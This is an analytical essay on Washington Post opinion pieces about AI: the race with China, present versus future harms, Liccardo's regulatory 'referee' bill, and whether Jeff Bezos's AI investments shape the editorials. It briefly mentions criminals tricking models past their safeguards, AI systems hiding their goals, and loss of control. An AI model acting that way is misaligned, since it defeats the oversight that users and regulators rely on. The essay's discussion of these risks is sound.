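David Ignatius, who writes about foreign affairs and intelligence, published *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?* in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The column described a report from a group led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who also paid for it. The group warned that without "targeted action" the United States would probably not close its technology gaps with China. If the United States lost the race, the group said, China would capture trillions of dollars, draw American allies into its sphere of influence, cut off the supply of microelectronics and annex Taiwan.

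Schmidt's group wanted an industrial policy, in which government chooses technologies and pays to develop them. Congress had just passed the Chips and Science Act to subsidise semiconductors, but Schmidt thought it was too little: "China has a Chips Act every year." Ignatius reported the objection that Schmidt and other technology executives were asking for subsidies that their own industry would profit from.

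Ignatius was more cautious than the group. He noted that China's growth was slowing, its government had damaged its own technology companies, and its population was aging. He concluded that it was "hard to say" whether America was losing, and that the report was useful mainly as a reminder of the consequences of defeat. Searches found no copy of a later column by him on AI. He has very likely written some, given his subjects, but without them it is unclear whether his view changed.

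Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote a guest essay for the Post in July 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat* (Ma, 2024) reports that he called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and listed steps for government and business to make sure that "democratic AI" beat "authoritarian AI". Altman had the same conflict of interest as Schmidt, because his company would build much of the democratic AI.

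A year before Altman's essay, the Post had published the opposite advice from Robert Wright, who writes the Nonzero newsletter. Wright (2023) argued in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, which the Post ran in slightly different form, that the United States should stop the slide into a second cold war and draw China into an international effort to guide AI. He began with Altman's own Senate testimony that if AI goes wrong "it can go quite wrong". Altman had proposed a federal license for the most powerful systems, but Wright thought domestic rules were not enough. He called for a change in foreign policy as large as George Kennan's 1947 proposal to contain the Soviet Union, but one aimed at engagement rather than containment. He added that readers could agree with him without believing that AI might wipe out humanity, because the social disruption would be dangerous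 enough.

There is good reason to think Wright is right about domestic rules, because a US license has no force over a model trained in China, and two governments that expect to fight each other will be tempted to skimp on safety to stay ahead. He has since written a book on AI and geopolitics. In an interview summarised in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, he challenges the "But China!" argument against regulation and warns that a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be destabilizing.

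Post columnist Marc Thiessen argued for racing on AI on September 17, 2026, the same month that Amodei called for a slowdown. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in the nuclear arms race. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more of them. But companies use each generation of AI to build the next, so a country with better AI also improves faster. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, as saying that once behind, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up". Anduril makes autonomous weapons and would gain from a race.

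Thiessen adds an argument missing from the editorial board's known attacks on a slowdown. If a lead can become permanent, a country that cheated on an agreement for only a few months might gain a permanent lead, so inspectors would have to catch it very quickly. But the same premise also supports Wright, because a government that believed it was about to fall behind forever would have a strong motive to sabotage its rival's data centers, or to attack, while it still could.

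### Present harms, future dangers and the nature of minds

The economist Daron Acemoglu told Post readers in 2021 to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now." He named several people who had warned about superintelligence, including Hawking and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, but urged readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and focused on harms already under way. He considered the loss of jobs the "most ominous" and also cited China's surveillance of the Uyghurs and damage to democratic debate. He called for "oversight from society and government."

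The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that Acemoglu's conclusion did not follow. Alexander could find no argument in the essay against future danger from AI except that AI is already dangerous. He countered that nobody would argue that because climate change is already causing wildfires, it cannot cause famine in 2100.

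He also checked the evidence on jobs. Acemoglu had cited a paper he co-wrote as evidence that firms which increased their use of AI by 1 percent cut hiring by about 1 percent. But the same paper found "no discernible relationship" between AI and employment across whole occupations or industries, which weakened Acemoglu's case for focusing on visible harms over speculative ones.

Alexander agreed that surveillance was a real evil, but he pointed out that electricity also helps a police state, and that more government oversight will not restrain a government that is itself the abuser. Superintelligence worried him because it would be "an entirely new class of actor" whose ethics people only partly control, whereas other technologies make human wrongdoing more efficient.

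Alexander is right about the logic. Acemoglu could have made a better argument by claiming that politicians have limited attention and that talk of distant threats uses it up. He would then have had to show that one concern crowds out the other. Alexander gives a reason to doubt this, because research into how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might also help reveal whether a more powerful system is hiding its goals. Acemoglu also reassured readers that AI had progressed almost entirely on "narrow tasks", without anything close to true reasoning, but that description no longer fits frontier models.

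In December 2025 the novelist Andrew Klavan and his son Spencer, a classicist, argued in the Post that no machine has a mind. As quoted in Ethics Alarms' *If A.I. Wrote a WAPO Op-Ed Piece to Set Us Up*, they say that people have long described the mind in terms of their latest device, from the wax tablet in Plato's time to the computer, and so fall for "the illusion that our minds are nothing more than machines." They believe AI lacks the "inner logos" with which humans structure and understand experience. Echoing the Psalms, they warn that people who credit their own creations with an inner life will stop valuing the human one.

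The wax tablet was a bad model of memory, and the computer may be a bad model of thought. This history is a fair warning about metaphors, but it doesn't prove that no machine could ever think. People who believe in a soul may accept the Klavans' conclusion anyway, but others will want an account of what the inner logos does that a machine could not.

Ethics Alarms, a blog, called the essay "irresponsible" and took it to mean that people have nothing to fear from AI, but the Klavans don't go that far in any of the sentences it quotes. They write about consciousness, and an AI could do harm without being conscious, for example by shutting down a power grid. The blog's sneer at the Klavans' lack of technical training is also irrelevant, because whether machines could be conscious is as much a question for philosophers as for engineers.

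### Sam Liccardo's referee

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, published *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* on May 22, 2026, the day after Trump cancelled the signing, a decision the editorial board welcomed. Liccardo (2026) complains of "whiplash" from the administration's reversals and asks Congress to bring order through legislation.

He is pessimistic about testing because, like The Glittering Eye, he doubts that anyone understands the models well enough to control them in advance. He adds that criminals can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards and that an AI agent might cause harm on its own. A regulator that bars products that fail fixed safety rules would therefore give false comfort. A referee would instead compare the products on the market and reward the safest. Under Liccardo's bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce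 Department, would identify the industry's best practices for each kind of risk, such as cybersecurity or privacy. A company whose model met them would gain preemption for that risk, which would shield it from liability under state law. The center would raise the standard as companies improved.

Under the plan, companies would compete for legal protection by making safer models, and a company that fell short could still sell its model. But the center would have to judge which models are safest, which will be hard if tests are as unreliable as Liccardo says. The industry's best practice may also be inadequate, and a victim harmed by a model that met the standard might then have no claim under state law. That is close to the reverse of the strict liability that The Glittering Eye proposed. The protection is also valuable only while state laws are a burden. If Trump's campaign against those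 laws succeeded, companies would be free of them without having to meet the standard.

Essays in favor of government intervention have therefore continued to appear since February 2025, including Liccardo's, in which he calls for a new law and a stronger federal agency. His essay is still a weak test of what the section will print, because he rejects the word "regulate" and warns that excessive rules would hand China "the keys to the 21st century". Three months earlier, in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, an article on his official website, Liccardo (2026) had opposed Sanders's data center moratorium, as the editorial board did. An essay in favor of compulsory licensing or an agreed slowdown with China would be a better test, but none of the known guest essays since February 2025 argues for either.

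## Do the owner's business interests explain the editorial position?

Several critics think the Post's editorials on AI follow Jeff Bezos's investments. He has invested heavily in AI, and the opinion section often doesn't mention this when it writes about AI. But the editorials also take the positions one would expect from any free-market page run by a former Wall Street Journal editorial writer, so the fact that they align with Bezos's investments doesn't show that the investments caused them.

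### What Bezos and the Post stand to gain from AI

Amazon is by far the largest of these interests. Bezos is its executive chairman and largest shareholder, and in November 2025 Tucker put his stock at more than $200 billion. He bought the Post for $250 million in 2013, so a rise of about an eighth of one percent in Amazon's share price increases his wealth by as much as he paid for the newspaper. *Jeff Bezos files to sell roughly $4 billion in Amazon shares* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he filed in August 2026 to sell 15 million shares, worth about $4 billion, but would remain the largest individual shareholder by a wide margin.

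*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon spent $128 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, largely on AI data centers. The company is spending more cash than it brings in, with free cash flow of negative $42.4 billion over the previous 12 months. A data center moratorium would make Amazon's existing centers more valuable, but the company is counting on opening many more. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that he expects sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing power, to grow 40 percent in each of the next two years.

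Amazon has also invested about $18 billion in Anthropic. When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, Amazon's 14.6 percent stake was worth about $161 billion at the offering price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon's shares carry no vote. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the services, and Amazon keeps a fee when customers buy Anthropic's model, Claude, through AWS. Amazon's own Nova models compete with Claude.

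Bezos is co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, his personal venture, which builds AI to help engineers design and manufacture physical products. It started in November 2025 with $6.2 billion and raised another $12 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $41 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation*). Bezos put his own money into both rounds and gives the company most of his time, according to 杨's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *贝索斯AI创业公司Prometheus完成120亿美元融资，估值达410亿美元*. Much of the new money will buy computing power, and Bezos said he could easily imagine Prometheus becoming an AWS customer.

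The Post also has its own business interest in AI. On April 22, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that ChatGPT would show summaries, quotations and links from Post reporting. OpenAI pays the paper for this, according to Paul Farhi's Washingtonian article *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers*. Digiday points out that earlier agreements with publishers such as Axel Springer and Time explicitly let OpenAI train its models on their articles, whereas the Post announcement covers only display.

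Engadget's *The Washington Post partners with OpenAI to bring its content to ChatGPT* calls the agreement unsurprising, given the two pillars and Amazon's investments in AI. But The Guardian, a left-leaning newspaper that Bezos doesn't own, announced a similar agreement two months earlier. Newspapers of all kinds want the money and readers these agreements can bring, so the Post's agreement is poor evidence of Bezos's influence.

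### What the opinion section tells its readers

In *'Washington Post' editorials omit a key disclosure*, an October 2025 report for the public radio network NPR, Folkenflik (2025) compared recent editorials with news about Amazon's business. He found three in two weeks that favored Bezos's interests without mentioning them. One praised the military's plan for small nuclear reactors. A year earlier, Amazon had bought a stake in a company developing such reactors to power Amazon's data centers. Another urged Washington, D.C., to approve self-driving cars quickly, under a headline that called safety "a phony excuse" for delay. Less than three weeks earlier, Amazon's self-driving car company, Zoox, had named Washington as its next market.

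The remaining editorial defended President Trump's demolition of the White House's East Wing to make room for a ballroom that Amazon was helping to pay for. After Bill Grueskin, a former Wall Street Journal editor, noticed that the editorial didn't mention Amazon's donation, the Post added it without telling readers that the text had changed. Only the other two editorials relate to AI. The one on self-driving cars is also an early case of the board dismissing a safety argument against an AI product.

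Ruth Marcus, a former deputy editorial page editor, told Folkenflik that in her time "we never knowingly failed to disclose" such conflicts. The Post and Adam O'Neal did not answer his questions.

Tucker collected Post articles on data centers and electricity for FAIR that November. He found no mention of Bezos or Amazon in the editorials on Trump's AI investment, the reactors or New Jersey's power prices. However, more than half of his examples are news stories, and several of those didn't mention the owner either. One, published on October 25, 2025, said that data centers were not the reason electricity prices were rising. Folkenflik says that Post reporters routinely disclose Bezos's interests, but Tucker's examples show that they sometimes don't. Some of the missing disclosures in the opinion section may therefore be due to carelessness.

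The most informative evidence came in June 2026 from Farhi, a Post reporter for 35 years, whose six-month search found no editorial or column against building data centers. The articles in favor sometimes disclosed near the end that Bezos owns the Post, but often they did not. The disclosure was missing from a June 8 editorial that attacked "finger-in-the-wind" politicians for opposing new projects, and from a 50-minute podcast in which James Hohmann and two columnists defended data centers.

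Washingtonian describes two guest essays that the Post ran without disclosing its connection to Amazon. On May 28, a former Air Force officer called data centers "foundational" to the country's military strength. An editor's note gave his credentials but didn't mention the Amazon connection. In March, another outside writer argued that blocking data centers would leave the benefits of AI to the wealthiest. This is probably the essay that Truthdig lists under the headline "Halting data center construction will entrench inequality", although Truthdig calls everything on its list an editorial.

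The Post's editors decide which outsiders to publish. Opponents of data centers are easy to find, so six months without one suggests that the editors didn't want one, or at least didn't look. The section did print letters to the editor in which readers debated the building boom, so the opposing view was not entirely absent.

On June 7, the day before the "finger-in-the-wind" editorial, the Post ran a front-page news story about residents fighting an AWS data center near Columbus, Ohio, with a disclosure about Bezos. He owns the newsroom as well as the opinion section, and he had a more direct interest in that data center than in most of what the editorial board discusses. If his investments shape the opinion pages, they must do so through the rules and the people he chose for that section, because ownership alone has not had the same effect on the newsroom.

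O'Neal and Hohmann did not respond to Farhi. A Post spokesperson, Olivia Petersen, told him that the paper tries to disclose Bezos's ownership in any editorial that refers to him or Amazon "in a meaningful way". She also pointed to the Post's published standards, which pledge to avoid "conflicts of interest or the appearance of conflict of interest" wherever possible. Her rule is much narrower than that pledge. It requires no disclosure in an editorial that defends data centers without naming any company, though such an editorial helps Amazon just as much as one that names it.

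The OpenAI agreement gets even less attention. Farhi found that the Post did not mention it even in columns specifically about ChatGPT.

None of these critics published a full count of how many of the Post's AI editorials carried a disclosure. Folkenflik and Tucker chose examples, and Truthdig is so hostile to the page's politics that it is unlikely to have looked for exceptions. The omissions left readers uninformed and the Post should fix them, but they don't show that Bezos told anyone what to write.

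### Money, principles and hiring

If Bezos's financial interest drives the editorials, they should support whatever makes Amazon and Prometheus more valuable, including subsidies and government contracts that a free-market editorial page would normally oppose. If the two pillars drive them, they should oppose both compulsion and subsidies, regardless of who benefits. If the editors' own convictions drive them, the editorials should resemble what O'Neal's former employers publish and express the same views on subjects that Bezos has no reason to care about.

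Support for data centers fits all of these explanations, so most of the critics' examples don't help us choose between them. Editorials on other subjects are more useful. According to Truthdig, the board has attacked capital gains taxes in the Netherlands and a California program that gives new parents 400 free diapers. Amazon sells diapers, but that is not a plausible reason for attacking the program. A board with these views would oppose a data center moratorium under almost any owner.

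The timing also counts against a purely financial explanation. Bezos has owned both the Post and a huge stake in Amazon since 2013. Media Nation's *The Washington Post runs three editorials failing to disclose Jeff Bezos' conflicts* recalls that Amazon's first employee, Shel Kaphan, said that year he would hate to see the paper become "a corporate libertarian mouthpiece", but its author, Dan Kennedy, thinks Bezos was an exemplary owner for ten years. The opinion section changed when the two pillars and the new editors arrived. Still, Bezos's interest in AI grew quickly over the same period, and without AI editorials from 2023 and 2024 to compare, the timing is weaker evidence than it could be.

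The financial explanation fits the board's positions on military spending better. The board backed $200 billion for the war with Iran and a Pentagon budget of $1.5 trillion, and Truthdig notes that AWS and Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, hold Pentagon contracts worth billions. Neither position follows from free-market principles. But many conservatives want both free markets and a large military, and O'Neal had promised a patriotic page, so ideology could also explain the board's support.

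None of the critics quotes an editorial on tax breaks for data centers, which would be the clearest test of whether the Post puts its owner's financial interests ahead of its principles. Tucker says the Post was delighted when Virginia offered Amazon up to $750 million to build its second headquarters there, but he doesn't quote an editorial on that either, and the offer came years before Bezos announced the two pillars.

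Bezos also has so many business interests that they can explain almost any editorial position. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave him a reason to want an editorial defending the company against the Pentagon in February 2026, but his Pentagon contracts gave him a reason not to want one. No such editorial is known, and a critic could cite his finances whether or not the Post had published one.

### The test of pre-release review

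The board's opposition to pre-release review in May 2026 looks like better evidence that it doesn't simply serve the companies in which Amazon has invested. One of them, Anthropic, wants more government testing than the board would accept. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model's release or reverse it, much as aviation regulators can ground an airplane. If the board simply served Amazon's investments, it should have had some sympathy for testing, but it rejected even a voluntary preview.

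This is only weak evidence against the crudest version of the financial explanation. Amodei wrote after Trump had signed the June order, and until then Anthropic had mostly campaigned for milder measures, such as laws requiring companies to publish their safety procedures. So the board was not opposing a demand Anthropic had already made.

Amazon's interests also differ from Anthropic's wishes. As a shareholder, Amazon may prefer that a model go on sale at once even if Anthropic's chief executive would rather have it tested first. A testing law might cover Amazon's Nova models and, given how much computing power Prometheus plans to buy, perhaps that company's models too. An Amazon executive had already warned that regulation could hold AI back, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Executive Says Government Regulation of AI Could Limit Progress*. Bezos's investments therefore gave the board no clear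 reason to support or oppose review.

The two pillars don't fully explain this editorial either, because the scheme was voluntary and the board had to argue that it would become compulsory. People who already distrust regulators readily make that argument, so the editors' own convictions are probably the best explanation.

Bezos seems to share those convictions. On May 20, 2026, the day before Trump cancelled the signing, he gave CNBC (2026) an interview at his rocket factory in Florida. *Bezos defends billionaires, hypes AI, talks taxes and praises Trump*, by Breuninger and Palmer, reports that he blamed government meddling for economic troubles, and a Wallstreetcn headline summarised him as opposing early regulation of AI. In June he said he supported reasonable rules, but that they should cover the uses of AI and not the underlying technology, as 杨 reported. He compared halting data centers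 to banning knives because some people misuse them. He also cited aviation as a model for regulation, as Amodei does, though Amodei compares the AI model itself to an airplane.

An opinion editor could learn all this from television, without any instruction from the owner. Bezos's hiring also made instructions less necessary. He wanted an editor whose answer to the two pillars was "hell yes", and O'Neal demanded the same of the staff. According to Truthdig, his first email told them that "simply being reconciled to these changes is not enough" and that he wanted people who were "genuinely enthusiastic". None of the critics reports that Bezos ordered or altered an editorial on AI. He is still responsible for the position, because he picked the principles and hired an editor who believed in them. It is much harder to know whether he did so to protect his investments or because he believes in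 free markets, since he has invested in the technology he says will do so much good.
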